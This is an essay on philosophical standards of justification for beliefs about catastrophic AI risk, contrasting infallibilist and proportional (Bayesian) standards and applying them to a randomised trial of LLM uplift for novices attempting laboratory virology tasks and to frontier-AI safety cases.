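# Standards of justification for beliefs about catastrophic risk from advanced technologies

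## What has to be justified when someone says a technology is safe or dangerous

A standard of justification is a test for when a belief is reasonable to hold. Philosophers have long argued over how strict the test should be, but engineers and regulators must settle on an answer whenever they decide whether to trust a reactor, an aircraft or a drug. AI developers now face the same decision. The decision is hardest when the belief concerns a catastrophe, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

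One belief of this sort is that a given AI model cannot help a novice, someone with little or no laboratory training, make a pathogen able to start a pandemic. The model here is a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers have to judge a similar claim before they release a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. What would justify believing that a model falls below this threshold?

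The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading LLMs of mid-2025 with safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet. Of the 77 participants with LLMs, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

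This result supports the claim less than it appears to, because so few people finished in either group that it fits a wide range of effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the low success rates they observed, their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled the five tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement for a typical task, but the range still included no improvement.

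Other evidence counts against the claim. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on biology questions answered at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the LLM group, 60 participants requested materials for the DNA-assembly task, but only 29 ended up with a combination of fragments and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to mistaken advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. So a belief that was reasonable about a mid-2025 model may not be reasonable about its successor.

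### Justification, evidence and credence

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not it turns out to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had excellent reasons to accept Newton's mechanics, although Einstein later showed it to be wrong. Most philosophers now accept that a justified belief can be false, a view called fallibilism. A belief can also be true but unjustified, as when someone makes a lucky guess. Evidence is whatever bears on whether the belief is true. In the pathogen case, the evidence is the completion rates, the test scores, the transcripts and the judgement of virologists.

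Evidence supports a conclusion either deductively or inductively. In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if nobody can make a pandemic pathogen without mastering a certain laboratory technique, and no novice can master that technique with only a given AI model for help, then no novice can make the pathogen with only that model for help. An inductive argument makes its conclusion more probable but doesn't guarantee it. If 77 novices with LLMs did no better than 76 without, that is some reason to expect the same of the next novice, but that novice may be more patient or better at asking questions. Putting the argument in deductive form does not remove this doubt, because the premise that no novice can master the technique still has to be tested by watching some novices try.

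Credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A person with a credence of 0.9 in the claim about the pathogen considers it nine times as likely to be true as false. Credences can change while the question remains open, which is roughly what happened after the trial. Subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. The outcome surprised most of them, and METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

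A probability may reflect chance (aleatory uncertainty) or ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Whether a dish of cells becomes contaminated on a given afternoon is partly chance, and even someone who knew the laboratory thoroughly could give only a frequency. Whether a model gives correct advice about a particular DNA assembly is nearly a fixed fact about the model. A credence of 0.5 that the advice is correct reflects ignorance, which an afternoon of testing could remove.

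Whether a probability reflects chance or ignorance matters for catastrophes because errors of ignorance do not average out. Suppose a thousand would-be attackers each have a one-in-a-thousand probability of success. If their chances are independent, about one should succeed. But the figure could instead reflect a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model makes such attacks easy for everybody. In that case, almost certainly nobody succeeds, but if the model does make the attacks easy, nearly all of them do.

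### Safety cases, risk estimates and evaluations

In practice, beliefs about safety rest on documents and tests prepared to inform a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its conclusion is called the top claim. The nuclear and aviation industries relied on safety cases well before AI developers became interested in them. According to Buhl and colleagues, the working assumption is that a system is unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

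A risk estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a specified harm occurs within a specified time. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit just below one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people, while Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use the example of 0.1% for a catastrophe over a system's whole deployment. Some estimates are made by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has an overall chance of under 1%, which she expects to stay extremely low even if an LLM helps with some of the steps. The result depends heavily on the inputs, however. If an LLM raised three of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would be about 4.6%, nearly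 six times as high.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Sets of virology questions are more common than evaluations like the laboratory trial, which is unusually slow and expensive. Evaluation results normally serve as evidence in a safety case or risk estimate, and METR, whose author helped run the trial, treats even a randomised trial as one source of evidence among several.

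### "Safe", "dangerous" and "not shown to be safe"

Calling a technology safe means claiming that its risk in a stated setting is below an acceptable level, and calling it dangerous means claiming that the risk is above that level. Both claims are about the technology, whereas "It has not been shown to be safe" is a claim about the evidence. A new test can make that last claim false even if the technology has not changed.

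When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it distinguished between being unable to rule out a risk and knowing that the model was dangerous. It applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, quote the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out" the risks in question was no longer possible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI and Google also added precautions in 2025 when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

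A safe system may have passed every reasonable test or may never have faced one, so its safety doesn't tell us whether anyone has shown it to be safe. If "shown to be safe" allows for error, a dangerous system can also have been shown to be safe, because reviewers can accept a well-supported safety case for a system that later kills people. Clymer and colleagues point to the inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft that had a safety case, in discussing how such arguments can omit a hazard without the reviewers noticing. Someone who knows only that a system has not been shown to be safe cannot conclude that it is dangerous, or that it is safe.

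Whether "dangerous" implies "not shown to be safe" depends on what "shown" means. It does if showing that a system is safe requires true evidence that entails its safety. If strong but fallible evidence is enough, a dangerous system could be shown to be safe.

People can easily mistake one of these claims for another. A trial that finds no significant difference can be reported as having found no difference. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, is more careful and says that the result gives the team some confidence that there was no large effect. People can also make the opposite mistake, concluding from a company's precaution that its model is a weapon.

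### Why experience teaches little about catastrophes

With most technologies, people can wait for a safety record to build up. Car accidents are frequent enough for insurers to price the risk, and for a few years of data to show how well a new braking system works. There is no such record for catastrophes. Successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* connects the lack of any AI-enabled attack with informed people's disagreement about how worried to be. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* likewise finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, but does not treat this as settling the matter.

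If the probability of an AI-enabled attack were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of three years without one (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the probability were one in ten million a year, three years without an attack would be almost certain. Three such years are therefore only about 1.4 times as probable under the lower figure as under the higher one, although the two figures differ by a factor of a million. Establishing the lower figure from a clean record alone would take about 30 million years without an attack, at the customary 95% confidence.

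Nor does the technology hold still while the record accumulates. METR counts four launches of new frontier models during the trial itself.

Researchers cannot stage a catastrophe to make up for the missing record, so they study a substitute task. Hong and colleagues had participants produce a virus that gene therapists use as a delivery vehicle. They left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the work into separate tasks. These changes made the trial easier than the real undertaking, but other differences may have made it harder. In the LLM group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and outside developers may need months to build tools that get more out of a model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

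A mistake may also be impossible to correct. METR proposes laboratory trials perhaps twice a year, with cheaper tests of each model in between, reasoning that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls if a later trial turns out badly. The proposal does not cover releases that nobody can roll back. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot recall the copies. A pandemic might be the first decisive evidence against a false belief that no novice could start one.

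### Two standards

The entailment standard holds that a belief is justified only if the evidence guarantees that it is true. The proportional standard holds that confidence in a belief should match the strength of the evidence for it.

By the entailment standard, the trial does not justify the belief that a model cannot help a novice, and neither would a trial a hundred times larger, since the next novice could always be the exception. By the proportional standard, the trial justifies somewhat more confidence in that belief for mid-2025 models, and the transcripts are a reason to extend less of that confidence to later models. The standards differ on whether a justified belief can be false, whether justification comes in degrees, and whether a person with good but incomplete evidence should withhold belief or hold a credence below 1. They also differ on how far a test of some cases can support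 a claim about all of them, and on whether a safety argument should aim to be like a mathematical proof. Both standards apply to warnings as well as reassurances. Someone who rejects the claim that a model is safe because the evidence does not entail it must also reject the claim that the model is dangerous, unless the evidence entails that claim.

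## The view that justification must rule out error

The demand that beliefs be immune from error is best known from René Descartes, who tried in his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) to find something he could not be wrong about. To test his beliefs, he imagined an evil genius with godlike powers who plants false beliefs in people's minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* explains that the victim would notice nothing, because the false beliefs would feel exactly like the results of careful observation and thought. The genius could also have produced any evidence the victim offered against him.

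Descartes thought one belief survived this test. The genius cannot deceive someone who does not exist, so Descartes could be sure of his own existence whenever he considered it. In *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, Willard-Kyle attributes the force of the example to the fact that nobody can falsely believe "I exist". Most later philosophers have found the doubt more persuasive than Descartes's answer to it.

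John Locke applied a similar demand to the physical world. *How Infallibilists Can Have It All* (Climenhaga 2023) quotes a passage in which Locke considers the properties that people find together in gold, such as its colour, weight and malleability. If we find four of them in a sample, it may be extremely probable that the sample has the fifth, but we still cannot be certain. Locke held that even the highest probability falls short of certainty, and that there is no true knowledge without certainty.

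### Infallibilism about knowledge and about justification

Infallibilism about knowledge is the view that people know only what their evidence entails or, in Climenhaga's version, only what is certain for them. Fallibilists about knowledge hold that people can know something even if their evidence leaves room for error. Infallibilism about justification is the entailment standard, which fallibilists about justification reject.

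A person can be an infallibilist about knowledge and a fallibilist about justification. An engineer who holds both views would deny knowing that a relief valve will open tomorrow, but could still have excellent reasons to believe it will. An argument that knowledge requires certainty is therefore not by itself an argument for the entailment standard.

Climenhaga distinguishes a person's being certain of a claim from the claim's being certain for that person. The certainty in question here is the second kind. The first is a feeling, and many people have it about claims that are false.

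Entailment alone is also not enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who believes that he is a living, breathing Superman and infers that he is alive. The inference is valid, but the belief it starts from is absurd. Similarly, a manufacturer who assumes that no component can fail may validly infer that the machine will never break down. The evidence must therefore be certain. The believer must also see that the conclusion follows from it. Climenhaga imagines someone who believes that 7,921 is not a prime number only because there is a prize for guessing correctly. Any evidence entails this mathematical truth (7,921 is 89 × 89), but the guesser has no good reason to believe it.

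### Arguments for requiring certainty

Suppose a regulator says, "I know this reactor is safe, but it might not be." The second half of the sentence seems to contradict the first. Climenhaga, in *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism*, argues that such sentences sound wrong because they are always false. He adapts an argument from the philosopher Dylan Dodd. If the regulator knows there will be no accident, an accident is not possible, given what she knows. If an accident is not possible in this sense, its probability for her is 0. So if she gives an accident even a one-in-a-million chance, she does not know there will be none.

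Leite argues in *Fallibilism* that fallibilists can agree that the regulator's sentence is false. "It might not be safe" means that nothing she knows rules out its being unsafe, so if she knows that the reactor is safe, she cannot truthfully add that it might not be. She can say, "I know that it is safe, although my evidence does not entail it," which sounds contradictory only to someone who is already an infallibilist. But she then has to call an accident impossible, in the sense that what she knows rules it out, while still giving it a probability above 0. Climenhaga finds it extremely implausible that she could do both.

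Whoever is right about knowledge, the contradiction disappears when the sentence is about justification. "I have good reason to believe this reactor is safe, but it might not be" sounds like ordinary caution. To get from Climenhaga's argument to the entailment standard, one would have to add the premise that it is reasonable to believe only what one knows. Anyone who thinks a justified belief can be false will reject this premise, since nobody can know a falsehood.

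Another argument is that any threshold below 1 looks arbitrary. If a probability of 0.9 were enough for knowledge, a rise from 0.89 to 0.9 would turn mere belief into knowledge, while an equal rise from 0.88 to 0.89 would not. Climenhaga takes this point from Laurence BonJour, who asked what could be so special about one "magic" level below the maximum.

It is also unclear whether the threshold should measure how probable a belief is on the evidence or how reliably it is formed. Climenhaga imagines a person who draws a ball, unseen, from an urn that holds one black ball and one white, and guesses its colour at random. The probability that the ball is black is 50% on her evidence, and her guesses are right half the time. If the white ball contains a hidden magnet that makes her guess black whenever she draws it, her guesses are right only a quarter of the time, but the probability on her evidence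 is still 50%. Probability and reliability can differ like this at any level below the maximum, so a fallibilist has to say which of them matters. Climenhaga argues that they coincide at the maximum, provided that the believer bases the belief on the evidence in the right way.

A fixed threshold can also lead to bad decisions. In an example from Climenhaga, acting on a belief gains $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. At a probability of 0.9, acting on it loses 10 cents on average (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $10). If the threshold is raised to 0.999 but the possible loss rises to $1,000, acting on a belief that just meets the threshold still loses money on average. For any threshold below 1, some possible loss is large enough to make acting on such a belief a mistake.

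These arguments count against any view on which every belief above some probability threshold is knowledge, or is justified, but not against the proportional standard, which has no threshold. A person who follows that standard and has evidence that makes a claim 90% probable has a credence of 0.9 in it, and can weigh the possible loss separately.

A more practical argument for requiring entailment is that the danger may lie in whatever a safety argument leaves out. A list that includes ninety-nine of a hundred hazards will not prevent an accident caused by the missing one. Clymer and colleagues raised the Nimrod crash in discussing this problem. The gaps are also not random, because authors leave out what they have not thought of and an attacker looks for whatever they left out.

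Trying to make an argument deductively valid exposes such gaps, because the author has to write down premises that would otherwise go unstated, such as that the next novice is no better at using a model than the people in the laboratory trial were. A reviewer can then question the premise, though writing it down doesn't make it more certain. The possibility of gaps is a good reason to state every assumption and a reason to be less confident where an assumption is weak, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse to believe anything until every assumption is beyond doubt.

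### What Climenhaga leaves for belief short of knowledge

Climenhaga makes a cumulative case for infallibilism about knowledge. He lists eight plausible claims about knowledge and argues that infallibilists can explain each more easily than most fallibilists can. One is that a well-supported belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. Infallibilists can explain this because a belief that is certain cannot be true only by luck. Another is that what people know is part of their evidence. Any claim has a probability of 1 given evidence that includes the claim itself, so if this is right, whatever people know has a probability of 1 for them. A third is that people who know several premises can come to know whatever they competently deduce from them. This can fail if each premise is slightly doubtful, because the doubts add up, as in the preface paradox.

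Climenhaga grants that the view may imply that people know very little. For the sake of argument, he assumes that the only certain facts are simple truths of reason and facts about one's own mental life. If so, people do not know what they had for breakfast, or even that they have hands. He defends accepting this result with the example of a man whose best friend is on trial for murdering his wife. The man has known the friend all his life, so he can reasonably dismiss a single witness, but he should change his mind after four more witnesses, fingerprints on the weapon and a confession. Climenhaga thinks that the combined evidence about what knowledge is should likewise overturn our confidence that we know we have hands.

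This theory allows for reasonable belief without knowledge. Climenhaga still assigns probabilities to uncertain claims, and he says in a note that acting rationally does not require knowledge. If the possible loss in his example were $1 instead of $10, acting on the belief would gain 80 cents on average and would be rational even if the belief turned out to be false. He also suggests that everyday claims to know may be loose talk, like saying it is three o'clock when it is two minutes past. An aviation authority that claims to know an aircraft is safe would then be speaking loosely, but could still have very good reasons to let it fly.

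Climenhaga's theory is compatible with the proportional standard for justified belief. His own argument for infallibilism about knowledge would not meet the entailment standard. He says that his eight considerations might not be conclusive individually but together provide strong support, which is less than entailment. Someone who accepts infallibilism for these reasons therefore holds a belief that could be false.

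### Hume's problem of induction

The main objection to the entailment standard comes from an argument that David Hume published in 1748. Suppose that a relief valve has opened correctly in all of its 10,000 tests, and an engineer believes that it will open the next time. Her observations cover only past tests. If they entailed that the valve will open, it would be a contradiction for it to open 10,000 times and then stick. There is no contradiction in that, so the tests do not entail her belief, and another 10,000 successes would not change this.

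The engineer might add a law of physics that implies a valve in this condition will open. But her evidence for the law also consists of past observations, which are consistent with the law failing next time. She must also assume that the valve's condition has not changed since she last checked it.

Hume's argument also applies to beliefs about the past and present. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends it to the belief that dinosaurs once lived in a certain place, and perhaps even to the belief that one is looking at a cat, since that seems to imply that the animal will not start to look and behave like a dog. Leite gives the example of knowing who is President, since one's evidence usually does not rule out that the President died in the past five minutes. By the entailment standard, then, almost no belief about the world is justified, not even the belief that brakes stop cars.

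Better procedures can reduce error but cannot rule it out. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026) separates errors caused by human weakness, such as a faulty memory, from the limits of inductive evidence, which even a flawless reasoner would face. A second inspector may catch a misread gauge, but even after 10,000 perfect readings, two inspectors have no guarantee about the next one. The chapter calls the hope that more effort will eventually produce a guarantee the "try-harder fallacy". It also rejects the pessimistic conclusion that without guarantees we have no basis for affirming anything.

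### How infallibilists can reply

One reply is to accept the sceptical result, as Climenhaga is prepared to do. This is tolerable for knowledge, because people who know very little can still have reasonable beliefs, but the entailment standard for justification removes that alternative. Under that standard, the belief that a thoroughly tested valve will open and the belief that a corroded, untested one will open are both unjustified, so the standard doesn't help someone choose between the valves.

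Infallibilists can also count more things as evidence. Leite discusses a proposal by John McDowell and Ram Neta that a person's evidence can include the fact that she sees that there is a table in front of her, which entails that the table is there. Leite doubts that this answers the sceptic, who will ask what justifies her in believing that she really sees it. Even if the proposal works, it does not extend to the future. An inspector who sees the valve open has evidence that entails that it opened today, but not that it will open tomorrow. Climenhaga leaves room for a similar view, on which people can be certain of facts about the outside world through perception and testimony. That view does not cover next year's accidents either, because nobody has witnessed them yet.

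In 1996, David Lewis tried to avoid both fallibilism and scepticism, which he called mad. He defined knowledge so that a person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those she is properly ignoring. She may properly ignore the possibility that a demon is deceiving her, but never a possibility that is actually the case. Suppose an inspector believes that a safety valve will open and ignores the possibility that it will stick. If the valve is about to stick, she did not know that it would open, even if she had no means of telling. The definition is also of little use in a safety review, where people disagree about which possibilities they can safely ignore.

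Jonathan Kvanvig makes the most direct attempt to deal with induction in a 2025 book, which Salow reviews in *Skepticism and Fallibilism* (2026). Kvanvig asks whether creatures recognisably like us could extrapolate from their evidence without ever going wrong. He answers that they could if they extrapolated only when doing so would settle every question, and if every truth left some trace for them to find. Salow replies with a world that contains only 100 black ravens and one white raven. An observer who has seen only the black ones concludes that all ravens are black. This settles every question for her, but she is wrong because she has not yet seen the white raven. Salow sees no repair except to wait until all possible evidence is in, which would no longer resemble the way anyone reasons. For beliefs about a catastrophe, it would also mean waiting to find out whether the catastrophe had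 happened.

### "Prove it is safe" and "prove it is dangerous"

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model and a critic wants to stop it. Under the entailment standard, Hume's argument implies that neither the company's prediction of no harm nor the critic's prediction of harm is justified, since both rely on extrapolating from past evidence.

The critic has an advantage with some narrower claims. If one novice makes a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, that shows a novice can do it, whereas no number of failures shows that no novice ever will. But one success in a supervised laboratory is not enough to show that the model is dangerous, because it does not establish that anybody will start an outbreak or how probable an outbreak is.

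Someone who follows the entailment standard must therefore withhold both beliefs, but the company still either releases the model or does not. The outcome then depends on a separate rule about who bears the burden of proof, whatever tests show. Placing it on the developer would block every release, however well tested the model, while placing it on the critic would allow every release, even of a model that has helped novices in every trial so far.

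A burden of proof is more useful when meeting it requires less than entailment. In a criminal court, the prosecution bears the burden but needs to prove its case only beyond reasonable doubt, which it can do with witnesses and fingerprints. According to Buhl and colleagues, the working assumption behind safety cases is similarly that the developer bears the burden but has to give only a convincing argument, not a proof. A company that adds safeguards once it "cannot rule out" a risk must also have a standard weaker than entailment in mind, since otherwise it would have had to add them to every model it made.

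People arguing about a particular technology can easily apply the strict standard only to the other side. A company may say that nobody has proved its model dangerous, and a critic may reply that nobody has proved it safe. If proof means evidence that entails the conclusion, both could say the same about any technology that will be used in the future, so neither remark is a reason to treat this model differently from any other.

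## The view that belief should match the strength of the evidence

The entailment standard leaves people with almost no justified beliefs about the future. Locke thought that knowledge required certainty, but in *Of Probability* (1689) he avoided this result by giving belief a separate standard. Someone who follows the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles knows that they do, while someone who has only heard it from a trustworthy mathematician has good reason to believe it but does not know it in Locke's sense. Locke wanted people to weigh all the reasons for and against a claim, and to believe it more or less firmly depending on how far one side outweighs the other. These reasons include how well the claim fits their own experience, how many witnesses support it, how honest and skilled those witnesses are, and whether anyone contradicts them.

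In *Of Enthusiasm*, a later chapter of the same book, Locke criticised people who took the strength of their religious convictions as a sign that God had inspired them. Zealots on opposite sides are equally sure of themselves, so being sure is no evidence of being right. Locke thought that someone who loves truth will not hold any claim with more assurance than the proofs warrant. Any further assurance must come from something else, such as passion or self-interest.

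Hume put the rule in its best-known form in *Of Miracles* (1748): a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Someone in Britain who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well, even if the June week turns out to be wet. He wrote that a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other support only a hesitant expectation, while a hundred against one support a fairly confident one. To measure the strength of the evidence, he proposed subtracting the smaller number from the larger. This can't be quite right, because the difference is 50 when the observations divide 100 to 50, but also when they divide 1,050 to 1,000, which is almost even.

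### Clifford and the evidentialists

The mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), treated the rule as a moral duty. He imagined a shipowner who doubts that an old emigrant ship is safe but talks himself out of his doubts because it has survived many voyages. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely thought the ship was sound, because he had no right to think so on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

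Clifford's standard is less strict than the entailment standard, because he did not think that sufficient evidence had to rule out error. He accepted that there is hydrogen in the sun because sunlight, seen through a spectroscope, shows the same bright lines that hot hydrogen produces on earth. The inference assumes that matter in the sun behaves like matter in a laboratory, which the lines do not entail.

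*Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) gave the view a more exact form. It holds that belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement about a claim is justified for a person if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. For example, nobody has evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is even or odd, so everyone should suspend judgement about it.

Evidentialism is broader than the proportional standard. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, different philosophers have taken "fitting the evidence" to mean that the evidence entails the belief, makes it probable, or is best explained by it. An evidentialist can therefore accept the entailment standard. The proportional standard adds that fit comes in degrees.

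Clifford and the evidentialists disagree about people who avoid finding things out. Feldman and Conee discuss a young physicist who is so busy admiring his own paper that he does not notice a colleague's devastating objection. They say he lacks intellectual integrity but his belief in his theory can still be justified, because his evidence has not changed. By this reasoning, a company that never tests its product might justifiably believe the product is safe and still be at fault for not testing it. Clifford would condemn the belief as well. The disagreement matters less if the company keeps its confidence proportional to its evidence, because a company that has not looked for problems learns little from finding none.

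### Updating a credence

Probability theory replaces Hume's subtraction with a ratio. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, then gives the new odds:

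odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Evidence that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind, however striking it is.

A simplified version of the claim about pathogens is that the AI models of mid-2025 made no difference to novices' chances of completing the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Suppose the only alternative is that the models doubled the odds of success. Four of the nine people who completed the tasks had LLMs. If the models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the probability of exactly four coming from the LLM group was about 25%. If the models doubled the odds, each had about a two-thirds chance of coming from the LLM group, and the probability of exactly four was about 10%. The unrounded probabilities give a likelihood ratio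 of 2.4 in favor of no difference.

The forecasters had expected the models to help a good deal. Suppose one of them started with a credence of 0.25 that the models made no difference, or odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 2.4 gives 2.4 to 3, or a credence of about 0.44. She should take the claim much more seriously but still think it slightly more likely to be false than true.

This calculation applies only to the tasks in the trial. The result's likelihood ratio is probably closer to 1 for the claim that the models cannot help a novice make a pandemic pathogen, because those tasks were only a substitute for the real work.

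### How much evidence there is

Two credences can be equal even when one is based on much more evidence than the other. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds weight either way. Keynes compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with an urn whose proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but we have more evidence about the first urn.

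The difference shows when more evidence arrives. Suppose someone draws a white ball from each urn and puts it back. The probability that the next ball will be white is still 1/2 for the urn with known proportions, but it rises to 2/3 for the other urn if every proportion was equally likely to begin with.

The trial's evidence had little weight. If a trial ten times as large had ended with 40 finishers in the LLM group and 50 in the other group, the evidence would have favored the same hypothesis, but the likelihood ratio would have been about 6,400 instead of 2.4.

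The weight of the evidence also helps in deciding whether to gather more. Suppose two reviewers each have a credence of 0.5 that a reactor's backup pump will start. One has read nothing about the pump, and the other has read twenty careful studies with conflicting results. Under Feldman and Conee's principle, both should suspend judgement, but the reviewer who has read nothing has much more to gain from further reading.

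### Believing whatever is probable enough

A reviewer either signs a safety case or doesn't, and most people talk about what they believe rather than about their credences. On the threshold view, to believe a claim is to have a credence in it above some level, and the belief is justified if the evidence makes the claim at least that probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* describes a standard version in which the claim only has to be more likely true than false. Stewart Cohen lets the level vary with the standards of the conversation, and other philosophers let it rise with the stakes.

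Any fixed threshold below 1 runs into the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so one may believe of every ticket that it will lose. If one may also believe whatever follows from one's justified beliefs taken together, one may believe that no ticket will win, even though one knows that some ticket will. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 does not help, because the same thing happens with a million tickets. An inspector who knows that exactly one of 1,000 valves is faulty, but not which, could reason in the same way to the conclusion that none of them is.

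David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, concerns an author who believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that some must be wrong. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% probable, the probability that all are true is about 5% (0.99^300). If the threshold for belief is a probability of 0.9, she should believe each claim and also that at least one is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true.

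Kyburg responded by denying that people may always combine their justified beliefs. The drawback is that someone can then justifiably hold a set of beliefs while knowing that they can't all be true. Keith Lehrer proposed a stricter test, under which a justified claim must also be more probable than any other claim that counts against it. The claim that one ticket will lose counts slightly against the claim that any other ticket will lose, and the two are equally probable, so neither passes. Martin Smith writes in *What Else Justification Could Be* that there is a tradition of arguments that such revisions are disastrous.

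The proportional standard does not lead to these paradoxes. A person can consistently have a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose and a credence of 0 that all of them will, or a credence of 0.99 in each claim in a book and 0.05 in all 300 together. The paradoxes arise only when she rounds the high credences up to belief and then ignores the remaining uncertainty. Someone who approves a safety argument premise by premise can make this mistake. If the argument has fifty independent premises, each 99% probable, the probability that all of them are true is only about 61%.

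### Starting points and exact numbers

Bayes' theorem determines how far evidence should move a credence, but not what the initial credence should be. After seeing the same trial, a forecaster who began at 0.5 instead of 0.25 would have ended at about 0.71 instead of 0.44. If any starting point is acceptable, two people can disagree greatly about a danger and both claim to be following the evidence.

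One traditional answer is to treat all possibilities as equally probable until there is evidence to separate them. The result depends on how one divides them up. "No help" gets a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are that the models help or do not help, but 1/3 if the possibilities are no help, a little help and a lot of help.

Bayesians usually reply that enough evidence makes the starting point unimportant. After the imaginary trial with 90 finishers, both forecasters would have a credence above 0.999. This reply works well where evidence is plentiful, but it doesn't help much with catastrophes. For those, people can base their starting point on whatever relevant experience they have, and state the likelihood ratio separately so that others can apply it to a different starting point.

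Deciding which experience is relevant can be hard. Locke tells of a king of Siam who believed everything a Dutch ambassador told him about Holland until he heard that the water there sometimes became hard enough to bear an elephant. The king then concluded the ambassador was lying. Hume tells a similar story about an Indian prince, and thinks the prince was right to ask for very strong testimony about frost. But Hume adds in a note that frost was outside the prince's experience rather than contrary to it, because people who have only seen water in a hot climate can't reasonably be sure what happens to it in a Russian winter.

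People who make predictions about a new AI model often have experience only of earlier models, just as the prince had experience only of warm climates. That doesn't mean they should expect a pandemic, any more than the prince should have believed every story about cold countries.

People also may not have credences as exact as the theorem requires. Hardly anyone can tell a credence of 0.44 from one of 0.45. Feldman and Conee defend evidentialism against a related complaint by pointing out that a standard can be correct even if people cannot always meet it, just as most students cannot meet some teachers' standard for an A. That defends the standard as an ideal, but a reviewer still has to decide what to report. A range such as 0.3 to 0.6 may describe her state of mind better than a single figure, and it doesn't imply more precision than the evidence can support. Locke himself used a rough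 scale that ran from full assurance down to conjecture, doubt and distrust.

### When a belief is probable but not justified

Smith argues that a high probability is not enough to justify a belief. He imagines that a random number generator sets his computer's background colour, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being red and is otherwise blue. He turns the computer on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the generator, walks in and sees a blue screen. Smith thinks the chance that Bruce is wrong, perhaps because he is hallucinating or the lighting is odd, is greater than one in a million. Yet Bruce may simply say that the screen is blue, while Smith should say only that it is overwhelmingly likely to be blue.

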